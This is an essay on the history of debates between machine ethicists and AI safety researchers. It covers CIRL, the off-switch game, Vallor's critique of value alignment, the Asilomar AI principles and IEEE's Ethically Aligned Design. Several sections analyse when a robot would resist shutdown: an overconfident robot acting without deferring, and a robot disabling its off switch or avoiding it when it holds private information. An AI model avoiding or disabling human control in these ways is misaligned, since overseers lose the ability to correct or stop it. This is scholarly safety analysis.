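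In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to align machines with people. First, a robot that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, IRL assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but someone who makes coffee quickly and silently teaches the robot less than someone who explains the steps and lets it ask what the buttons do.

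Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for a human and a robot. Both get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises them as it watches her. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of cooking together. Both players score 1 if they make the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise, so she has a reason to begin with an ingredient that only that dish needs.

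An example in the original paper shows how much teaching can matter. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips. A robot that starts with no information about θ and assumes she is acting this way learns only that θ is above 0.5. It takes the middle of the remaining range, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. The total is worth 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8, to her.

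If she makes one of each instead, a robot that expects her to teach it concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is worth 51. She loses 0.04 on her own turn but gains more than 3 overall.

In his essay, Russell described the simplest version of the approach, with one person and one machine. The person has preferences and more or less acts on them. The machine aims to satisfy these preferences but has to find out what they are. Much of the ethicists' criticism was about whether people have such preferences and reveal them in what they do.

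### Why an uncertain robot would accept being switched off

Omohundro had argued that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, because it cannot win games while switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether this still holds for a robot that does not know exactly what its goal should be.

The robot in their game is considering an action worth *U* to the human. *U* can be negative, and only the human knows its value. The robot has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, which is worth *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, announcing its plan and waiting while the human decides whether to press the switch.

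A human who judges correctly will allow the action if *U* is positive and press the switch if it is negative. The result is worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger, so the expected value of deferring is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, and therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

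The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. Deferring is never worse than this, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to *U* being +10 and 0.4 to *U* being −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the human has information it lacks, so it doesn't need a rule telling it to obey or a dislike of power.

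This depends on the human's choice being related to *U*. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, her choice would give the robot no information about *U*. Deferring would then be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real people are somewhere between a perfect judge and a random one. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. If her error rate is *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it is the best option until she is wrong about 43% of the time.

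A more confident robot tolerates much less error. The table compares the first robot with one that is 98% sure its action is good, with the same payoffs of +10 and −20.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 4% |

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors illustrated this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible. That conclusion is reasonable for a toddler, but a machine that was very confident in its own judgment would treat adults the same way.

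The researchers assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to *U*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human is responsive, and less when it has a strong opinion about the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised both assumptions as unrealistic and worked out what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of human error. It found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

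Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is of little use. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it easier to correct but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The larger danger is an overconfident robot. Suppose the true odds are 60% but a faulty model makes the robot 98% sure, and the human is wrong 10% of the time. The robot acts without asking, for an average result of −2, when deferring would have averaged 4.6. The theorem is still correct, but it describes what is best according to the robot's beliefs, which in this case are wrong.

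Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it could disable the switch, find out *U* some other way and then choose, it would get 6 in the example, more than the 4.6 it gets by deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time. So the result does not mean that a machine that learns human preferences will always let people switch it off. At a public event in December 2018, reported by the Carnegie Council, Russell said that the proof fails once the uncertainty about the objective goes away.

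### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Vallor objected mainly to the vocabulary of utility functions, rewards and preferences, which has no ethical content of its own and could describe an immoral agent as easily as a good one. Terms such as justice, dignity and autonomy do have ethical content, because calling something unjust already gives a reason against it. Many ethicists doubted that a machine could represent such values as preferences to optimise.

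She supported this with cases in which autonomy and safety conflict. We don't lock rational adults in padded rooms to keep them safe, but we do make them wear seat belts and helmets. People make these trade-offs all the time and can defend them, even though no fixed rule determines how much weight each value should get.

The examples rule out always putting one value first, but they are compatible with a utility function that counts both. Suppose a helmet law gains 20 points for safety and loses 1 for reduced freedom, while confinement gains 50 and loses 1,000. The totals are +19 and −950, which matches most people's view that the law is acceptable and confinement is not. The off-switch derivation also allows *U* to include dignity, if the human cares about it.

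Explaining where the numbers come from is much harder. A motorcyclist may ride without a helmet every day and still vote for a law that requires one, so her behaviour and her vote suggest different weights. Vallor wrote that neither the preferences we express at a given moment nor those we have shown in the past reliably capture what we ought to do. The Duke group later found that people often change their answers about the same kidney patients, which gives her some support. A machine cannot learn a person's trade-off if the person has no settled one.

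The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) made the disagreement easier to state by distinguishing between AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. The patient who refuses her medication instructs the machine to take the pill away. If she often skips doses, her revealed preference is to skip this one too. Her ideal preference is what she would choose if she understood the risks and was thinking clearly. Her interest may be in staying alive, and her values may include making her own decisions.

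Vallor's criticism works best against revealed preferences. Russell wanted machines to infer the preferences behind people's mistakes, which are closer to ideal preferences. A machine that sees a chess player blunder should conclude that he wanted to win and miscalculated. But as in Owain Evans's project, the machine needs a theory of which choices count as mistakes. This is easy in chess, because everyone knows the object of the game, but whether the patient's refusal is a mistake is partly an ethical question, and observing more refusals will not answer it.

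### Other people's preferences

The off-switch result also covers only one person. If an action is worth +10 to the robot's owner and −50 to her neighbour, and she does not care about the neighbour, she will let the robot proceed, leaving the neighbour worse off even though the robot deferred correctly.

Russell recognised that machines would have to serve many people, and the workshops made him take the difficulties more seriously. He told the Carnegie Council audience that most AI researchers, if they thought about it at all, would add up everyone's preferences. Ethicists at the workshops kept telling them to read more. One problem is the "utility monster", a person who feels everything so intensely that a machine maximising the total would give that person all the resources. Russell noted that other people would have a reason to pretend to be utility monsters. He also asked whether a machine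 should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice.

Russell, with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, had added a puzzle. When people disagree about the facts, a machine that serves them all should give more weight over time to those whose predictions come true. Suppose two people share a machine and start with equal weight. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and the other at 20%. Each would accept a deal that favours her if her own forecast is right. If it rains, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the better forecaster has four times as much say. This can be efficient, because both agreed to it in advance, but Russell admitted that it has unsettling consequences for moral philosophy.

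Vallor's case is strongest here. A machine could learn each person's preferences perfectly and still have no way to decide whether good forecasters deserve more influence or whether malicious preferences should count. Somebody has to make those decisions on ethical grounds. Designers or legislators could choose the rule and program it in, so the machine itself may not need moral concepts, but they would then be doing the work that machine ethicists had been asking for.

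### Alice, Bob and the reasons for an action

Vallor's second criticism was that behaviour does not reveal reasons. People often behave badly, so somebody must choose whom a machine watches to learn ethics. But even if it watches good people, she argued, a machine that learns only patterns of behaviour will miss what makes the behaviour right. Adapting a point from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, she said that good people choose actions because they are moral, rather than making them moral by choosing them. People also use their reasons to explain themselves, take responsibility, settle conflicts and learn from their mistakes, and a machine without reasons could do none of this.

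Russell replied with a thought experiment. Alice and Bob each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two young children. Alice gives by reflex, while Bob is moved by Connie's situation and first considers giving the money to a shelter instead. A virtue ethicist might say that Bob's response has a value that Alice's lacks. Russell thought this was much harder to argue if Alice and Bob were machines with no subjective experience. He reasoned that we build machines to bring about consequences, so if the consequences are the same, the computations behind them have no moral importance.

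This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that moral reasoning in a machine is valuable for its own sake. It is less convincing against Vallor, because it assumes that Alice and Bob do the same thing. We can infer little from one identical donation about what each would do next. If Connie were a fraud, Bob might notice, while Alice would still hand over the dollar. Reasons can matter even if only consequences are valuable in themselves, because nobody can test a machine in every situation it will meet, and its reasons, or whatever plays their role in its software, help determine how it behaves in the untested ones.

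Russell could accept all this and say that designers should choose whichever kind of processing gives the best results. It would then be an empirical question whether machines that use moral concepts behave better in unfamiliar situations than machines that infer preferences. Neither essay offers an experiment that would settle it.

Vallor's point about accountability does not depend on the machine having experiences either. If a care robot stops pressing a patient to take her medicine and she dies, her family will want to know why, and "this is what nurses usually did" is a poor answer. But a machine could fluently give a false or irrelevant reason, so its stated reasons are useful only if they are the ones that produced the action.

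### Rules, and machines with their own ethics

Vallor also criticized machine ethics systems built only on explicit rules as likely to be brittle. Immanuel Kant's ban on lying, for example, seems to require honesty even towards a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Nobody can list every exception to such a ban in advance, but a ban without exceptions will conflict with other duties, and there is no accepted rule for deciding which duty should take priority. A machine with such rules will sometimes make serious mistakes, get stuck, or choose arbitrarily.

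People face the same conflicts, but Vallor noted that they can talk to one another about hard cases. A CIRL robot also asks when it is unsure and treats the answer as evidence, which the Andersons' reminder system could not do. In this respect, Russell's machine is closer to Vallor's picture of a moral agent than a program that only follows rules. However, it asks what a person wants, and she also wanted it to discuss what is right.

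Vallor preferred a hybrid approach. One possibility, which she called purely hypothetical, was to model it on how people acquire virtues, starting with simple rules and good examples and gradually developing judgement. This might require artificial emotions, and if that meant creating beings that could suffer, building them might be wrong.

Vallor expected defenders of value alignment to raise two objections to a hybrid. It would be superfluous if IRL could align machines reliably by itself, which was the point in dispute. It might also be unsafe, because a machine with its own ethical intelligence could change its mind about ethics and move away from human morality and interests. The off-switch numbers show when this would be dangerous. A machine that is 98% sure its action is right will overrule anyone who is wrong more than 4% of the time, whether its confidence comes from moral reasoning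 or from studying people's preferences. A value-learning machine also becomes more confident as it learns, so the danger is not limited to machine ethics. Designers could make a moral reasoner uncertain about its moral conclusions, as Russell's group made its robot uncertain about preferences.

But a moral reasoner can go wrong in one more way. Russell's robot always aims to satisfy human preferences, however badly it understands them. A machine that aims at what is right could decide that human preferences don't matter much, and its designers would have no theorem to rule this out. If they make it defer to people as a matter of principle, they limit its moral independence, and the system is again a hybrid.

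### What each side conceded

By the end, the positions had moved closer. Vallor accepted that learning from behaviour has considerable advantages over programming explicit rules. Russell wrote that the workshops had been very helpful in connecting his idea of provably beneficial AI with the social sciences' attempts to define human welfare and morally correct action. He also listed problems that his framework had not solved:

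- People may not have consistent preferences. Daniel Kahneman had argued that the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it disagree about how good it was, so a machine would have to choose which to serve.
- Preferences change, and machines can change them. Russell thought that social media algorithms had pushed people towards extreme views because extreme people click more predictably. A machine that satisfies preferences must not be allowed to do so by altering them.

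The second problem is awkward for anyone who defines a good machine as one that gives people what they want. Russell called the effect of social media a catastrophe, which implies that some ways of changing people's preferences are bad even if those people end up content. He asked for new philosophical work on when a change of preference is rational.

They remained further apart on how urgent AGI was. Vallor reported that the safety researchers compared it to a massive asteroid, arguing that nobody would ignore a 1% chance of one hitting Earth this century. Many machine ethicists replied that fear of a speculative machine would take attention and money from the harm that existing systems could do in hospitals, courts and armies. The comparison supports doing some research now, but the 1% for AGI was only a guess, whereas astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit.

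Vallor thought the two research programmes did not conflict in principle, because both aimed at human safety and flourishing. She proposed that machine ethicists use techniques such as IRL to make their hybrid systems less rigid. In return, machine ethicists could help value alignment researchers design reward functions that were more sensitive to context and social norms. She also proposed that the two groups together warn policymakers and companies against automating safety-critical systems too early.

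These proposals are sensible, but they left each group working on its own kind of system. Vallor wrote that the two programmes could continue independently, as before, and that joint work could speed them up. She also admitted that they would compete unless both had enough money and talent, which was hard to achieve in practice.

### Later arguments

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Colin Allen had already suggested combining the approaches in a learning system that acquired virtues. They thought this might be the best way to make a machine's sensitivity to values stable, although the machine learning of 2008 was not capable of it. Wallach saw value alignment as a similar bottom-up method, and hoped the workshops would show whether new techniques had made the idea feasible.

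Wallach and Vallor returned to the dispute in their 2020 chapter, *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue*. Its abstract opens with the same sentence as Vallor's essay and repeats her complaint that utility functions and preference optimisers have no intrinsic ethical significance. They ask what engineers lose by leaving out concepts that do. Her essay had presented the two approaches as partners, but the chapter's subtitle suggests moving from one to the other.

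*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) also turned to virtue, combining the two sides' ideas. It argued that a machine could solve the value alignment problem by imitating people of good character, and that a machine with the virtues of temperance and friendship towards humans would not pose a control problem. Temperance is a plausible answer to Omohundro's worry about machines that acquire resources without limit. But the proposal assumes that engineers can install the virtue and check that it is there, which is most of the difficulty. Somebody would also have to choose the people to be imitated, as Vallor had pointed out about IRL.

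In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Joe Cruz was even more optimistic. He argued that fully general intelligence would require a body, and that having one would lead AI to share the foundations of human morality, such as coordination, sociality and the recognition of shared resources. But people have bodies and share these foundations, and they still cheat and kill one another. The argument also does not cover powerful systems without bodies.

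Russell made his case to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He had presented it at the Carnegie Council the previous December, using the example of a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The machine might give tumours to the whole human population so that it could run more trials at once. A person given the same goal would understand it in light of other concerns, or refuse it as ridiculous. Russell proposed that the objective stay in people and that the machine be uncertain about it. A machine ethicist could take the same example as evidence that the machine needs to know why it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent.

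Safety researchers continued to refine the model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers situations in which the players do not see everything. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the robot has seen a test result proving that *U* is +10 but cannot share it. The human knows only the original odds, which give the action an expected value of −2, so she is right to press the switch. But the robot would get 10 by acting and 0 by deferring, so it still has a reason to avoid the switch.

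The ethicists became less sure that their own discipline had the answers. In a 2022 Carnegie Council podcast, Wallach said that he and Vallor had both expressed concern that ethical philosophy was inadequate for the problems raised by AI and other new technologies. But machine ethicists still objected to learning morality from behaviour. In 2026, Knoks and Slavkovik criticised the ghost-avoiding Pac-Man agent much as Vallor had criticised IRL eight years earlier.

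## The 2017 Asilomar conference and its AI principles

Value alignment, the idea that Russell and Vallor disagreed about, is one of 23 principles for AI that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in January 2017. FLI settled on them at the Beneficial AI 2017 conference at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel on the future of AI had met in 2009. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired that panel, were on the organising committee with Russell, Francesca Rossi and three others. According to the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), 146 people attended the main conference, which followed a two-day workshop for FLI's 37 grant recipients.

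### How FLI chose the principles

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out what vision of AI the field shared, if there was one. They collected opinions from existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, and looked for overlaps so they could shorten the list. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only principles that at least 90% of them accepted.

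If all 146 people voted, a principle needed 132 supporters, so 15 opponents could block it. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) includes biographies of 18 people from Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet. There is no sign that they voted as a bloc, and several were safety researchers, but a principle that nearly all of them opposed could not have passed.

A 90% threshold favours wording that few people object to over wording that many people strongly want. If 120 attendees wanted a principle that machines should give moral reasons for their decisions and 26 objected, it would fail with 82% support. If all but five could accept a principle that machines should respect human values, it would pass with 97%, even if most of its supporters thought it too weak. FLI's account does not include the rejected versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything like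 this happened.

Some people agreed with the same surviving principle but disagreed about the issue it addressed. Principle 19, on "capability caution", advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities because there is no consensus. Daniel Weld, who held one of FLI's machine ethics grants, agreed with it as a scientist. But he was bothered by what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, because he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, took the same principle to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

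Principle 18 is against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but not against the weapons themselves, so a general who wants them could agree with it. The attendees included Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had campaigned for a ban.

One of the principles makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of research. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, defended this loose wording in an interview with the technology site Gizmodo. He hoped people would interpret the phrase in many ways, because what mattered was that developers thought about the consequences of their tools. Loose wording is reasonable for a first statement by a new field, but it means that readers can learn little from a signature about what the person would do differently.

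### Whether the principles require moral reasoning

Four of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern both machine ethics and AI safety.

**Value Alignment** (principle 10) requires designers of highly autonomous systems to make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". It concerns only what a machine aims at and does, so Vallor's example of an aligned machine with completely amoral reasoning would satisfy it. Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell at Berkeley, explained the principle in Russell's terms. She said that robots will optimise whatever we tell them to, so we need to tell them to optimise for the world we actually want. Rossi called this the principle closest to her heart, but thought it should also cover systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. Her own project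 was about people and machines deciding together, and the published wording leaves out many such systems.

Under principle 11, "Human Values", all AI systems should be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". These are the ethical terms that Vallor found missing from the language of utility functions. But a system can be compatible with an ideal without having any concept of it. For example, a cash machine that hands out the right amount, which Moor used as an example of an implicit ethical agent, already meets this principle.

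The ideals can also conflict. A care robot might work for a family in which, by custom, the eldest son makes medical decisions for his mother. Cultural diversity is a reason to follow his instructions, but her rights are a reason to follow hers. Either the designers decide in advance which takes priority, or the robot has to judge the case itself, which Wallach would call functional morality.

Principle 16, Human Control, says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. It allows machines to use moral reasoning but doesn't require it. A hospital could let a robot decide when to call a doctor, and could give it a moral principle like the Andersons' for doing so. But a machine that overrode its users' objectives because it judged them wrong would violate Principle 16. This restriction fits the safety researchers'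 worry about machines with ethical views of their own.

**Common Good** (principle 23) allows the development of superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. This duty falls on the developers, who would have to know what the ideals are, and somebody would have to establish that they are widely shared. The machine itself, however, might only need the right goal.

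None of the four principles requires a machine to reason morally. The word "moral" appears only once in the 23 principles, in principle 9, which is about the responsibility of designers and builders. Principle 8 comes closest to requiring reasons, since a system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human can audit. This does not apply to a care robot. If a care robot caused harm, principle 7 requires only that people be able to find out why.

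A machine ethicist could still argue that the principles cannot be met in practice without moral reasoning. If a user's chosen objective violates somebody else's rights, the Human Values principle is a reason for the system to refuse. Designers can program refusals for the violations they foresee, but an assistant that takes requests of any kind will also have to recognise violations they did not foresee. This is a good argument, though Russell could reply that a machine might learn to recognise them from people's reactions.

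The attendees also left open which values a machine should have. Principle 2 lists this question among those that deserve research funding. Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that there was "a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values" at Asilomar, but little discussion of what those values were. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question, and warned that an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology, or even a weapon.

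### Machine ethicists at the conference

Of the 149 biographies in the booklet, only Wallach's mentions machine ethics by name. Grégory Bonnet, a computer scientist at the University of Caen Normandy, lists "moral reasoning and computational ethics" among his research topics. Five more attendees had worked on moral judgement in machines or had grants to do so. Vincent Conitzer, Rossi and Weld held three of FLI's four machine ethics grants, and Joshua Greene was a partner in Rossi's project. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, had an FLI grant to study how teaching should shape the understanding and ethics of a young AI.

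That makes seven people, fewer than 5% of those in the booklet. The total rises to ten with Lin and two FLI grant holders, Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, who worked on weapons and liability. Allen, Moor, the Andersons, Arkin, Bringsjord and Vallor are not in the booklet. Five attendees worked at MIRI alone, and Bostrom and Omohundro, who had both missed the Hastings workshops, also attended.

According to the schedule in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's workshop for grant recipients opened with a session on value learning, in which the machine ethicists Conitzer and Rossi spoke alongside Russell and Owain Evans. The four then sat on a panel about future directions. Evans presented work on inferring the preferences of ignorant and inconsistent people, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford. In its 2015 call for proposals, FLI had listed machine ethics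 under law. Now researchers from two of its machine ethics projects shared a session with safety researchers working on a closely related technical problem.

The main conference was less mixed. FLI devoted Saturday to human-level AI and superintelligence. None of the seven was among the nine people who discussed what would happen if someone built AGI, or the six who discussed technical research that could make the outcome good. Wallach and Rossi spoke on a panel on AI and ethics, the last event on Sunday morning before people went home. The breakout sessions were scheduled for Friday and Saturday, so the panel came too late to influence them.

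### Wallach's talk on silos

Wallach gave his own talk on the last afternoon of the grant recipients' workshop, in a session on governance and ethics. The slides for Wallach's *Silo-Busting* (2016) carry the wrong year, since the programme shows that he spoke on 5 January 2017. His subtitle was "Building a Transdisciplinary Community for Beneficial AI", and he listed 18 fields that such a community could draw on:

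- **Ethics and philosophy:** moral philosophy and applied ethics, machine ethics, engineering ethics, philosophy, naturalistic philosophy, philosophy and computing, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.
- **Safety of complex systems:** managing complex adaptive systems, testing, forensics, resilience engineering, and joint cognitive systems, which treats people and machines as one working unit.
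- **Robots and emotion:** robotics, social robotics, and affective computing, which deals with machines that detect or express emotion.
- **Policy:** science and technology policy, soft governance, and agile or adaptive governance.

The grouping shows how much wider Wallach's plan was than a meeting between machine ethics and AI safety, though the grouping itself is not his. None of the Asilomar biographies mentions resilience engineering, affective computing or deontic logic, which supports his complaint that some of these fields were missing. Value alignment had a separate slide with only Stuart Russell's name on it.

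Wallach also listed tensions from the Hastings workshops. These included the familiar divisions over AGI and the difficulty of the problem, misunderstandings over vocabulary, and a conflict between "naysaying" and "ways forward".

He then turned to governance, and suggested pilot projects for his coordinating committee in AI and robotics and in synthetic biology. The slides do not propose a joint research project for machine ethicists and safety researchers. The workshop would have had a suitable audience for such a proposal, since Conitzer, Rossi, Russell and Evans had all spoken there the day before.

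### Signatures and California's support

Anyone could sign the principles online. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) put the number of signatories at more than 1,500 by the end of January 2017. Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300, of whom 880 were AI or robotics researchers. By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed, according to AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The share of AI and robotics researchers fell from about 38% to 31%. FLI's page still showed the same total, 5,720, in 2026, so either people had stopped signing or FLI was no longer updating the count.

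California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting the principles on 30 August 2018, after a unanimous vote in the State Senate. The resolution created no enforceable rules. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, praised the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) as a statement of shared values that would also reinforce the state's competitive edge in AI.

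Another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a second resolution in June 2023. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2023) would again express support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. An Assembly committee treated it as uncontroversial. According to the bill's record, it went to a judiciary committee that August. It presumably passed later, since AGORA lists it as enacted.

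### Bill Hibbard's refusal to sign

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin scientist who had written about AI safety and ethics, attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (1 February 2017) explains why he would not sign the principles. He thought principles 7 and 8, on harm and judicial decisions, were much too narrow. He argued that advanced AI will affect people in ways too complex and subtle for them to notice, so developers should tell everyone what all such systems are for and how they work.

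Hibbard connected the need for transparency to the principles' vague wording. Principles 10 and 11 depend on human values, but people have conflicting interests and disagree about values, and the principles provide no way to balance them. Without transparency, he argued, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably. He gave the example of an AI that knows a person well enough to help her and can use the same knowledge to change her political opinions. Principle 12 would let her manage her data, but she would not know what the system was using it for.

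Hibbard answered two objections. The first was that publishing methods would help people who want to build harmful AI. He replied that data is a bigger obstacle than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by the computing power and electricity they use. The second was that companies and countries would lose their competitive advantage, but he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh this.

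His case for publishing what systems are for is stronger than his case for publishing how they work. If a company has to state its system's goal, outsiders can at least argue about whose values it reflects. The code would mean little to most people and might help a malicious group. Transparency would let more people take part in conflicts of value, though it would not settle them.

Hibbard thought that he or his co-authors, the robot maker David Hanson and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, could have argued for a strong transparency principle if FLI had invited them. The principle would still have needed 132 votes, and the attendees included 18 people from Google and DeepMind, which kept much of their work secret.

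Gizmodo's main criticism was that nobody would enforce the principles or update them. Lin answered that norms can change behaviour without legal penalties. He cited the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, still followed because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. That norm concerns a specific weapon, however, so violations are much easier to detect than a company's violation of an ideal of human dignity.

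### The 2019 conference on AGI

FLI's next conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, took place in Puerto Rico that January. In *Beneficial AGI 2019*, Kirsten Gronlund of FLI explained that many groups had appeared since 2015 to make present and near-future AI safe and beneficial, so FLI now wanted to look further ahead. The conference aimed to explore how to design AGI that would help create the best future for humanity, and how to reduce the risks. Designing such AGI is partly an ethical question, so machine ethicists might have expected a larger part in the conference.

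They got a slightly smaller one. The table compares the Asilomar booklet with the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019).

| | Asilomar, 2017 | Puerto Rico, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 149 | 135 |
| Biography mentions machine ethics or computational ethics | Bonnet, Wallach | Wallach |
| Others linked to research on moral judgement in machines | Conitzer, Greene, Rossi, Steunebrink, Weld | Greene, Pereira, Rossi |
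| Total | 7 (4.7%) | 4 (3.0%) |

Luís Moniz Pereira, a Portuguese computer scientist, was new. His biography does not mention machine ethics, but he co-wrote the 2016 book *Programming Machine Ethics*, so the biographies are only a rough guide to what people work on. The numbers are also so small that one or two more invitations would have removed the difference.

The end of FLI's grants probably explains part of the decline, because the grants had given machine ethicists a reason to attend its conferences. Conitzer, Weld, Steunebrink, Roff and Asaro all held grants from the 2015 round and came to Asilomar for the recipients' workshop. The grants covered three years, and none of the five is in the 2019 booklet.

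Ethicists still attended in Puerto Rico, including Peter Railton, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan, and Iason Gabriel, who was working on value alignment at DeepMind. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, had written a thesis on an ethical framework for AGI based on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. These people approached ethics through value alignment or AGI, whereas Lin, Asaro and Roff had come to it through robots and weapons.

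The biographies in the booklet also differ by generation. The doctoral students listed include Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah and William Saunders, who all worked on AI safety or value alignment. No student's biography mentions machine ethics.

### How people use the principles now

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still described the Asilomar principles on its website as a guide to its own work and as one of the most influential sets of governance principles. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* page also calls them "formative" for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. The principles have become reference material elsewhere too. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, for example, reprints them in its glossary and recommends them as a guide to responsible development. Neither FLI nor Rutgers gives an example of a developer who changed a system to comply with the principles.

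FLI's position on superintelligence has become stricter. Principle 23 allows its development only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity. In 2025 FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. These conditions do not include serving shared ethical ideals. More than 106,000 people had signed the statement by spring 2026, over 18 times as many as had signed the Asilomar principles.

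## The IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

A few weeks before FLI's guests voted on their principles at Asilomar, IEEE, an engineers' association with more than 400,000 members, published a much longer statement on the ethics of AI, the 136-page *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). It was the first product of the Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which IEEE had launched in April 2016, the month of the first Hastings workshop. One chapter was about embedding values in autonomous systems, and another was about the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The document thus covered both machine ethics and AI safety, but the committees behind the two chapters shared only one member and cited no works in common.

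### How the initiative worked

Volunteers wrote the document. John Havens, who had been at the first Hastings workshop, ran the initiative, and Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, chaired its executive committee. Eight committees each wrote a chapter made up of "issues", with some background and a set of "candidate recommendations" for each issue.

More than 100 people contributed to version 1. Anyone could comment on it until March 2017, and IEEE received over 200 pages of responses. By version 2, in December 2017, the group had grown to more than 250 people, and the document had five new chapters and over 120 issues, up from about 80. IEEE asked for comments again and, according to its *EADv2 Feedback*, changed only their font and spacing before posting them. The third and final version came out in 2019, titled "First Edition".

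IEEE warned readers of version 1 that committee members might not agree with everything in their own chapter, and that a name on a list was not an endorsement. The document was neither a standard nor IEEE policy. IEEE's committees could be more specific than FLI, whose 90% rule at Asilomar filtered out anything contentious. But nobody seems to have had the job of reconciling the committees' chapters.

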